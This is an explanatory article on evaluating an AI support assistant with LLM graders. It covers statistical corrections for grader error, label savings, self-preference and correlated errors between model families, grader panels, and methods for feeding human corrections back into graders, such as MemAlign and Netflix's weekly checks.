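Suppose the manager labels another 100 replies, 80 good and 20 bad. The corrected score is then 80%, plus or minus about 12 points at 95% confidence. The raw score has a smaller margin, about six points, but it is centred on the wrong number. Lee and colleagues simulated a similar case with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labelled ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

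The formula still works when the share of good replies changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In an evaluation loop they may change, because each round changes the replies. Suppose new instructions lead the assistant to promise refunds on sale boots in a way the grader often misses. The grader's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the true pass rate falls from 80% to 75%. The grader now passes 77.5% of replies. With the old error rates, the formula corrects this to 82%, so the corrected score rises even though the assistant has become worse.

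In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this kind when Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. A grader that prefers its own model's outputs would produce a similar mismatch. In the biology tests, a correction that assumed the grader had the same error rates on both models' answers produced a confident comparison in the wrong direction. Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some outputs from each system and checking J for each before using the correction. For the shop, this means labelling new outputs whenever the assistant changes much.

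### How many labels a grader can save

If the manager has to label replies anyway, the shop could use the labels alone. With 100 replies labelled, 80 of them as good, the margin is about eight points, compared with 12 for the corrected score. The correction formula uses the labels only to measure the grader's errors and does not use the share of labelled replies that were good. This lets a team label a sample with extra bad replies, but it wastes information if the sample is random.

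Even with unlimited replies to grade, the correction beats labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 89% on both when the true pass rate is 80%. It needs about 85% when the pass rate is 50%, the easiest case. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough.

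Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a random sample of replies graded by a person. It takes the model grader's pass rate on many replies and adds the average difference between the two sets of grades on the sample (the person's grade minus the grader's). A refined version gives the grader less weight when its grades track the person's less closely. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the person's grades alone.

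| Method | Centre of the estimate (true rate 80%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score, 200 replies | 76% | ±6 points |
| Correction formula, 200 replies and 100 labels | 80% | ±12 points |
| 100 labels alone | 80% | ±8 points |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, 200 replies and 100 labels | 80% | ±7 points |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can save. Their theorem assumes that:

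- the grades are pass or fail
- the labelled outputs are a random sample
- the method gives the right answer on average and treats the grader as a black box
- the grader agrees with the correct grades at least half the time, but no more often than the system itself produces good outputs

Under these conditions, a grader can at most halve the number of human labels a team needs, however many outputs it grades. A team that needed 1,000 labels without the grader would still need at least 500 with it.

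The proof uses the correlation ρ between the grader's grades and the correct ones. Adding unlimited grades to *n* labels is equivalent to having at most *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels, and the last assumption keeps ρ² at or below one half.

For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 replies are good and the grader agrees with the correct grade 90% of the time. Then there are 100 bad replies and 100 grading errors. At best, the grader catches every bad reply but also fails 100 good ones, so half of its flags are false and a person still has to find out which. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels are worth up to 180. A grader that passes every reply also has 90% agreement, but it saves no labels.

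A grader weaker than the systems it grades can also rank them in the wrong order. If it marks answers by comparing them with its own, a system loses credit for every question it gets right and the grader gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that, on questions with two possible answers, the ranking is exactly reversed when every system correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus others. Even at 95% agreement, bias can make a score five points too high or too low, so two systems could swap places unless their true scores differ by more than ten points.

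In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the grader less than doubled the value of the labels in every case except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The actual gain was often much smaller than the limit. Newer models don't remove the limit, because it depends on how the grader compares with the system. The limit doesn't apply when grading is easier than the task. For example, a grader that makes half as many errors as the system could make each label worth up to four. The theorem doesn't cover the shop's case, because its grader is right 88% of the time and the assistant only 80%. Even so, the shop's 100 labels would be worth at most about 175.

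### Do graders follow the criterion?

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reasons, for example by failing long criteria or passing confident answers. One test is to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations and criteria written by clinicians. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

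Those two models wrote the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, graded both sets. In most pairs where the verdict didn't flip, the grader had failed the answer under both criteria (82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama). This could sometimes be correct, since a reply that never mentions a time limit fails both "says that the limit is 30 days" and "says that there is no limit". The low flip rates may therefore reflect incomplete answers as well as a grader that ignores the criterion.

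In a second experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. Qwen graded both correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and got both backwards in 17.8%. A separate coin toss for each grade would produce each outcome 25% of the time. Qwen's grades did depend on the answers, but they were too unreliable to use.

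The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the grades from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this doesn't show that the grader ignored the answers.

These results are weak evidence about stronger graders. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and an output that people had labelled. The outputs were long research reports and logs of coding agents. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

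| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size and age as Bagaria and colleagues' grader, was close to chance on the reports. Qwen3.5-9B, which is only slightly larger, did far better. The best models did almost as well as people, although the comparison favours people somewhat because their own labels helped to decide the correct answers. The researchers had removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a shop's own criteria may have more of these problems.

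*Rubrics Carry the Standard* provides more direct evidence that newer graders respond to the criteria. With Claude 5.5 models as graders, hand-written checks passed 96% to 100% of correct security reports, and generated checks passed at most about 8% of the same reports. The generated checks required things that the task did not, such as advice on fixing each problem, and the graders enforced them. Switching between the three Claude models changed these pass rates by only a few points. Without a checklist, all three passed every correct report but also most reports that missed a finding, apparently because they had no instruction to check for completeness.

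Even strong graders' scores depend on how a rubric numbers its scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent, and left the criteria unchanged. When GPT-5.4 scored summaries again on the original scale, it repeated its score 86% of the time. On the reversed scale, it gave the equivalent score 82% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, agreement fell from 90% to 65%. The drop was more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of grader and test. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results.

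The shop can run a similar test on its own grader. For each criterion, the manager writes pairs of replies that differ in one fact, such as "we can exchange your sale boots" and "we can refund your sale boots". A grader that follows the criterion "promises nothing that policy forbids" should pass the exchange reply and fail the refund reply.

### When people disagree

The correction formula assumes that every reply has one correct grade. Lee and colleagues state this assumption: either people agree, or a rule settles their disagreements. The two groups in Peng and colleagues' study disagreed on 9.6% of cases, even though every criterion was meant to be objective. The researchers rechecked each of these cases to settle the disagreement.

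When people disagree, a common rule is to take the majority grade, but this can make a model grader look better than it is. Suppose three people grade 100 replies as pass or fail. They all agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. A model grader that matches them on the 80 and grades the rest at random agrees with the majority on about 90 replies. Any two of the people agree on only about 87 on average, so the grader seems to do better than a person even though it grades the difficult replies at random.

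*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this pattern in evaluations of code summaries and descriptions of code changes. Pooled labels often made graders appear to match or surpass people when people disagreed. The study instead groups outputs by how far people agreed and compares graders with people within each group. In the example, this would show 100% agreement on the easy replies and 50% on the contested ones.

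The shop's response to a contested reply should depend on why people disagree. If someone overlooked a sentence, a second look settles it. If the criterion is unclear, the manager can decide what it means and rewrite it. But two careful people may understand the criterion the same way and still disagree about whether a reply is too blunt for an angry customer. Neither is wrong, and a grader that always agrees with one of them will sometimes disagree with the other.

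Agreement depends on whose grades the team uses and how it combines them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines cases where more than one rating can be right, and gives examples in which measures of agreement conflict. Some teams use the disagreement between raters to set a target. Netflix, for example, uses an acceptance band based on how far its raters differ. For a refund policy, the shop may prefer one person to decide, since customers need consistent answers. For tone, it can keep each person's grade and report how often the model grader falls within their range. If the manager and a colleague disagree on one reply in five, a model grader that agrees with the manager 95% of the time reflects the manager's taste, and customers may prefer the colleague's.

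## Shared errors when related models write, answer and grade

The shop may well use one company's models to write the questions, answer them and grade the answers. Any mistakes those models share don't lower the score. Suppose they all count boots worn once outdoors as "unused". The model that writes the questions includes one about such boots and expects the assistant to accept the return. The assistant accepts it, and the grader passes the reply.

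Shared errors can inflate the score substantially. Suppose that 40 of the assistant's 200 replies are bad, so the true pass rate is 80%, and that two graders each pass every good reply. One grader misses 20% of the bad replies, for reasons unrelated to the assistant's mistakes, which gives a pass rate of 84%. The other misses 80% of them because it has the same gaps as the assistant, which gives a pass rate of 96%.

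| | Independent grader | Grader with the same gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies that pass | 8 (4% of all replies) | 32 (16% of all replies) |
| Reported score | 84% | 96% |
| True share of good replies | 80% | 80% |

The second grader also hides improvements. If new instructions fixed all 32 of the errors it misses, the true share of good replies would rise from 80% to 96%, but the score would stay at 96% and give an optimizer no basis for keeping the new instructions. Correcting the score doesn't help if the team measured the grader's specificity as 0.8 on another model's replies, because the formula then turns 96% into 95%.

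Relatedness can also distort comparisons between systems, in three ways:

- A grader may rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other models (self-preference).
- It may favour a model that learned from its outputs (preference leakage).
- Test items may suit models from the family that wrote them.

### Self-preference, or a better answer?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and compare the summaries in pairs. The models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for them grew as recognition improved.

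GPT-4 may prefer its own summaries because they are better. The study has a partial answer to this objection: if two models compare the same two summaries and each prefers its own, they can't both be right. But this doesn't show which model is wrong, or whether the cause is favouritism or ordinary misjudgment. Later studies have tried three ways to separate these two causes.

One way to test whether a model favours its own answers is to compare how different models rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The table shows six of the eight models. The first two columns of figures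 are calculated from the study's published averages.

| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Opus 5 ranked itself first nearly every time, but the other models ranked it second on average, so the gap between the two rankings could hardly have been larger than one place. The Qwen models ranked their own answers below most others, but still higher than the other models ranked them.

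Those standards may be wrong too. The study's review by doctors is unfinished, so nobody knows which rankings are closer to a doctor's. A model that favours thorough answers will also tend to write them, and might rank a similar answer just as highly if another model had written it. Showing the names slightly reduced the average difference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so recognising a name isn't the cause.

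A second way is to look only at outputs that code can prove wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often each of 12 graders passed its own wrong outputs, and divided this by how often it passed wrong outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The 80% and 20% in the shop's example would give a ratio of 4. On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

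When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still 14, 15 and 7 in the three hardest of four groups. This suggests that the ratio is not only due to GPT-5's bugs being harder to spot than other models'. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when grading the program, and then the bug looks correct, so the ratio needn't reflect favouritism in the usual sense.

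The third way is to replace the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, keeping the grader and the question the same. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a grader was to choose each of these over a better answer. On exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, and other models' wrong answers with almost the same probability. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were about 65% and 42%, so a real preference for its own answers remained.

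Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries and found no remaining self-preference. Most of their graders were small or from 2024, and larger models often kept more of the preference, so newer models may well show more.

The 89.6% figure is not reassuring for a team that tests only one assistant. It comes from questions on which the grader's own answer was worse, and on those questions the grader often chose a bad answer no matter which model wrote it. Such a grader favors no model, but it still misses the errors it would have made itself.

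### Graders and the models they trained

Many companies train a small, cheap model on a larger model's answers. If the larger model then grades the smaller one, it may favor answers that share its own habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained versions of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the resulting models.

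The preference leakage score is the percentage by which each grader's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two graders' rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% with one small model and 28% with the other. If the students were equally good, a score of 24% would mean each grader gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other grader's student 38%.

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score only measures differences between the two graders, so this doesn't prove that either was fair. It would also be zero if both favoured the same student for the same bad reason.

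Leakage fell from 24% when the teacher itself was the grader to 9% when the grader was another model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo grading GPT-4o's student, and to 3% when the grader came from a different series. Giving a small model four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, without training it on them, produced no leakage. A team that only edits prompts therefore faces less risk of leakage, though it may not know whose outputs its supplier used to train the assistant.

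The graders couldn't recognise their students' writing, with accuracies between 30% and 53%, but style still seems to explain part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Tests that suit their authors

The evidence that tests favour models from the family that wrote them is weaker. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied search systems on 82 queries, 51 written by people, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older model. Plots of the results suggest that GPT-based systems do better on GPT-4's queries, but there were only 18 of these, and the statistical analysis didn't test for this effect.

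Rahmani and colleagues tested what happens when GPT-4 decides which search results are relevant. All kinds of system scored higher with GPT-4's judgments than with people's. Systems based on GPT gained a further 0.032 on one measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, but had no significant additional gain on another. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems.

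### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

Using different model families to write, answer and grade helps only as far as those families make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. That baseline is too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models would also choose them more often. But a grader that relies on its own answer will mark a shared mistake as correct, whatever the reason for the agreement.

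*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 130 models, more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when each was compared only with models from other developers. The paper's measure of similarity, like Cohen's kappa, adjusts for chance agreement, so two strong models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right.

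Goel and colleagues also gave nine models free-text answers from 39 models to grade without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, Qwen 7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say proving the cause would require making a model less similar to its grader without making it worse.

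### What the usual remedies leave in place

A grader from another family cannot prefer its own outputs, because none are in the test. It also avoids most preference leakage, as long as the assistant didn't learn from the grader. But models from different families still share many errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, graders' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. If the outside grader is also weaker, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the benefit of its independence.

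Teams can also mix question writers. When Majurski and Matuszek pooled questions from several models, the pooled test ranked models much as human questions did (a correlation of 0.91). That is close to the best single writer's result, so pooling helps a team that doesn't know which writer is best. Pooling can't supply kinds of questions that none of the models write, such as the one-word "Timetable?" that students typed.

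A panel of graders from different families takes a majority vote. This works well if the graders err independently, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. With *r* at 0.39, the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such graders would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that a panel of 32 was still worth about two votes on similar tasks, and that replacing some of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones improved the panel.

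The panel was right on 72.0% of Kohli's main set of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. On two other sets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team needs human labels to find out which grader is best. Without them, a panel is still a sensible choice, because the average grader on the main set was right only 67.5% of the time. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes and did better than any of its members.

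In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a five-family panel also reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The greater danger is a unanimous mistake. All nine of Kohli's graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent graders would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of the 51 may be fair disagreements, since the set deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently. Still, adding another grader won't reveal a mistake that every family makes, such as counting boots worn once as unused.

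Anchor items, which are questions written by people with answers graded by people, are the only one of these remedies that brings in information from outside the models. They let a team measure the grader's errors on each system separately, which Fiedler recommends, as do Kim, Garg and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested several ways of reducing preference leakage on comparisons that people had labelled. Adjusting the grader's scores with a held-out set cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't help. Anchor items can still miss a fault if there are too few of them or if the people who wrote them didn't think to ask about it.

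The support manager should also read some of the replies that pass. Shared errors are among them, so a manager who checks only the failures will never see them. In the example at the start, 32 of the 192 passing replies are bad, or one in six. A manager who reads 20 passing replies chosen at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one bad one. If a fault affects only 1% of passing replies, a sample of that size would miss it about four times in five.

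## Human corrections as examples, rules and memory

When the support manager finds a bad reply among the passes and changes its grade, only one grade improves. To improve later grades, the correction has to reach the grader. It can carry a new grade, a reason and a rewritten reply. Take the reply that told the owner of the clearance boots, "I'm sure we can sort something out":

| What the manager supplies | In this case | What the grader can learn |
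|---|---|---|
| A new grade | Fail | Something in the reply is wrong |
| A reason | "The customer will take this as a yes" | Which part is wrong, in words that apply to other replies |
| A rewritten reply | "We can't refund sale items, but we can exchange the boots" | What a good answer to the same question looks like |

If the manager fails a reply without giving a reason, the problem could be one of many, such as a tone that is too casual or a missing 30-day limit. A rewritten reply gives the grader a matched pair, but if the manager also changed the greeting and the length, the pair doesn't show whether the promise caused the fail. Adding the rewrite to the assistant's instructions as a model answer would change the system under test as well as the grader.

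### Four ways back into the grader

The simplest way to use human corrections is to paste them into the grader's prompt as examples, as Chase announced for LangSmith in 2024. According to LangChain's documentation, the tool adds five examples by default and chooses them at random if there are more. If the manager has made 40 corrections, each has a one-in-eight chance of being chosen, so the correction about clearance boots will usually be missing when the grader reads another reply about them.

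The stored examples are also skewed, since they come from the grader's mistakes. Most of the shop's corrections changed a fail to a pass, so most of the examples would be passes and could make the grader too lenient. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, a guide to a similar tool, recommends that at least 30% of the examples be good and at least 30% bad.

In LangSmith's later tool, a person edits the grading prompt. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) describes a screen that compares the grader's scores with human scores on a labelled set. After each edit, the user checks the alignment score, which is the percentage of examples on which the grader and the human agree. The LangChain documentation suggests starting with at least 20 examples. With 20, one changed grade moves the score by five percentage points. Because the user edits the prompt while looking at those examples, the documentation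 advises adding new ones to test it.

A second way is to retrieve the stored corrections that most resemble the reply being graded. This avoids the random draw, but the results depend on how the search measures similarity. A third way is to turn corrections into general rules, such as "fail a reply that hints at an exception to the policy". One rule can cover many replies, but a rule that is too broad can fail a legitimate offer to exchange sale boots.

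The fourth way is to give the labelled replies to an optimizer, which rewrites the grading prompt and keeps the versions whose grades better match people's judgments. *SPEAR* (2026) does this for the graders of several commercial products. Another optimizer, GEPA, has a model read the grader's errors and propose a better prompt.

The evidence on whether corrections in a prompt help is mixed. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew examples from 20 labelled samples, and the grader's agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a test of only ten samples. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B grade answers to clinical cases. Adding five examples scored by physicians improved agreement on some tasks but reduced it on another from 76% to 67%. A prompt optimized with GEPA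 reduced agreement on one task from 72% to 63%.

Training the model on the same physicians' scores worked better, raising agreement on all five tasks by 4 to 15 points, though Cohen's kappa fell on one task, from 0.68 to 0.60. Qwen3-32B is fairly small, and stronger models may make better use of examples, but adding more corrections to a grader's prompt doesn't necessarily improve its grading.

### MemAlign's two stores

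Databricks' *MemAlign*, released in 2026, combines rules with retrieved cases. Suppose the manager has explained two corrections, the failed promise about boots and the exchange offer that should have passed. MemAlign processes them as follows:

1. A model turns the explanations into general rules, such as "fail a reply that hints at an exception" and "exchanges of sale items are allowed". These go into the store of rules.
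2. The two replies go into the store of cases, with the manager's feedback.
3. When a new reply arrives, the grader receives the original criterion, every rule and the most similar cases (five in Databricks' tests).
4. If the policy changes, the manager can delete or overwrite the rules and cases that are out of date.

Suppose the assistant now writes, "Sale items are final, but pop in on Saturday and ask for me". The message contains no outright promise, but the first rule applies, and the boots case is an example of such a hint. The exchange case should keep the grader from applying the rule too widely.

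Databricks ran its own tests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and up to 50 examples per dataset. In one set of ten grading tasks, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, while three prompt optimizers, including GEPA on a light setting, took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On examples the grader had already received feedback on, MemAlign's accuracy was often above 90%, but the optimizers tended to level off in the 70s and 80s. On new examples, MemAlign was better at judging whether answers were correct and roughly tied with the optimizers on the other kinds of task.

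The tests therefore support the claims about speed and cost more strongly than any claim about accuracy. A high score on old examples comes partly from looking up the answer, since the store already contains those cases. The lookup is still useful, because the manager will not want to correct the same reply twice.

Written reasons worked slightly better than bare grades with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed with more. This result came from a single criterion.

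Two official guides make larger claims that are inconsistent with each other. The guide for MLflow, the open-source software that includes MemAlign, promises 30–50% fewer grading errors. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* promises a 30–50% improvement in agreement. If a grader already agrees with people 80% of the time, the first claim would raise agreement to 86–90%, while the second would raise it above 100%.

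Databricks also used MemAlign on graders for its own coding agent, which writes machine learning notebooks. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues compared the graders with experts on 50 notebooks. They split the notebooks into four parts and graded each part with a grader that had learned only from the other three. They measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's on a three-point scale.

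| What the grader scored | Error before | Reduction with rules and cases | Reduction with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Use of the trained model | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.294 (not significant) |
| Handling of missing data | 0.474 | 0.421 | 0 |
| Logging of experiments | 0.062 | No significant change | Error rose to 0.396 |

Three of the nine graders improved significantly with both stores. Their error fell by 74% to 89%, but some of these gains come from few notebooks because not every dimension applied to all 50. The missing-data figures would fit a drop from nine points of disagreement to one across 19 notebooks. The results with rules alone suggest that a distilled rule can do harm without cases to show where it stops applying.

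*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test from outside the company. Its graders use a similar memory, with a third store for borderline cases and conflicts between criteria. With 50 pieces of expert feedback, one grader's kappa rose from 0.620 to 0.742 on 249 held-out answers. The published rates imply that only 22 of those answers broke the rules. The grader caught 18 of them, up from 13, but its false alarms rose from five to seven. A majority vote of three graders with memory caught 21 with two false alarms, so the vote contributed at least as much as the memory.

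### Reasons and weekly checks at Netflix

Netflix has tested short explanations of its recommendations, for example that a holiday romance resembles one the member has watched. A model wrote hundreds of thousands of these a week, and graders determined which ones members could see. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built and kept checking these graders.

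The team began with about 900 labelled explanations. Some came from the product, experts wrote some, and a model generated others that were meant to be hard to judge. About 54% were labelled as fails, a far higher share than in the product, because the team needed enough bad examples to learn from. Every fail had a written reason.

Three graders each apply a rubric for one essential criterion and give a verdict and a reason. When a grader and a person both fail an explanation, a second model checks whether their reasons match. Another model then rewrites the rubric, using the cases where the grader gave the wrong verdict or correctly failed an explanation for the wrong reason. The loop keeps the rubric with the best validation score, which weights catching bad explanations three times as heavily as passing good ones or matching people's reasons.

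The reasons for failing an explanation matter because the model that wrote it uses them to try again. The model gets up to three retries, after which the system drops the explanation. Suppose the shop's grader and the manager both failed the boots reply, the grader because it left out the 30-day limit and the manager because of the promise. An assistant that followed the grader's reason would add the limit but leave the promise in.

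Kong and colleagues tested whether reasons helped by running the loop with and without them, using eight random seeds that each reshuffled the training, validation and test data. On the first criterion, the loop with reasons caught more bad explanations but also rejected more good ones. On the second, the original rubric already scored near the maximum, and the two loops did equally well. On the third, every rewrite based on verdicts alone made the rubric worse, so the loop without reasons kept essentially the original, while the loop with reasons improved on it.

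The eight runs make it unlikely that a lucky split explains the result, but they reuse the same labelled data. On 300 pairs, the model that compares reasons agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time, though it comes from the same family as the graders and may share some of their errors. Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with general optimizers such as GEPA.

Each week of the live test, people regraded about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new titles. At least three raters reviewed each one, and the majority grade became the reference label. The team then scored the grader and each rater against those labels. An alert goes off if the grader falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure.

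Suppose three raters catch 90%, 84% and 78% of the bad explanations. Their average is 84%, with a standard deviation of six points, and the alert goes off if the grader catches less than 72%. If they instead catch 95%, 80% and 65%, the average is 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the grader can miss half of the bad explanations without an alert. The threshold deliberately drops when raters vary more, so that a hard week doesn't count against the grader, but a team with inconsistent raters would therefore get few warnings.

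A five-week A/B test among tens of millions of mobile app users compared members who saw explanations with members who saw none. The explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions in which someone found something to play by 0.3%. Both increases are relative and statistically significant. They are evidence that the explanations were useful, but not that correcting the graders helped, because no group saw explanations from a pipeline with uncorrected graders.

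The grader stayed within the raters' range every week, so automatic retuning never ran online, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested it only offline. Weekly reviewers noticed problems that were missing from the agreement scores. For example, two stand-up specials could share the same tags but be a poor comparison because they came from very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every criterion and still read oddly. When a pattern recurred, experts revised the guidelines and the team retuned the graders to match.

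### Loops without people's corrections

A loop can also turn a grader's mistakes into rules for the product. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator, a model that helps three people discuss, negotiate or reach agreement. It follows a playbook of written rules. A model proposes changes to the playbook, and a grader compares what the facilitator would do under the old and new versions.

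The first grader agreed poorly with people (kappa 0.29). When the researchers used it, the loop produced a rule that the facilitator must speak after every fixed number of turns. None of the human annotators endorsed such a schedule.

To correct the grader, 20 annotators judged 50 moments from real discussions, with four votes on each. Liu and colleagues studied the disagreements and found that people considered how the discussion was going before they judged the facilitator. Under the revised rubric, the grader therefore first classifies the discussion into one of six states, such as productive, confused or stalled, and quotes evidence for its choice. If a message misdescribes the discussion, its content score can be no higher than two out of five.

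Kappa rose to 0.70, and the remaining disagreements were all on moments where the annotators had split two to two. But kappa was measured on the same 50 moments that had guided the revision, so agreement on new ones is probably lower.

With the revised grader, the loop started from an empty playbook and produced 53 rules. The grader rated the resulting facilitator above ones with expert-written prompts in 61.4% of 736 held-out decisions, counting ties as half. In live discussions, the new facilitator spoke about 25% less often, and people reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60 for the expert prompts) but rated it about 0.3 points less productive. The two groups were in separate studies, and the second group had lower expectations of AI facilitators from the start, which may explain part of the difference in productivity ratings.

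Some graders revise their own instructions without any human labels. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a grader chooses the better of two answers, then chooses again with the answers in reverse order. If the choices differ, the grader reviews its reasoning on that case and updates its instructions. On one test with images, the share of pairs that GPT-4.1 judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8%, at 3.9 times the cost.

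Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a mistake that the grader makes in both orders. In their results, GPT-4.1 originally made the same choice in both orders for 80.1% of pairs and the right choice in both for 52.9%, so it was consistently wrong on 27.2%. After the updates, it was consistent on 94.0% and consistently wrong on 29.2%. The grader had become more accurate, but also slightly more likely to repeat a wrong choice. If the shop's grader always counts boots worn once as unused, this method won't correct it, but one note from the manager might.

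### Contradictory, narrow and wrong corrections

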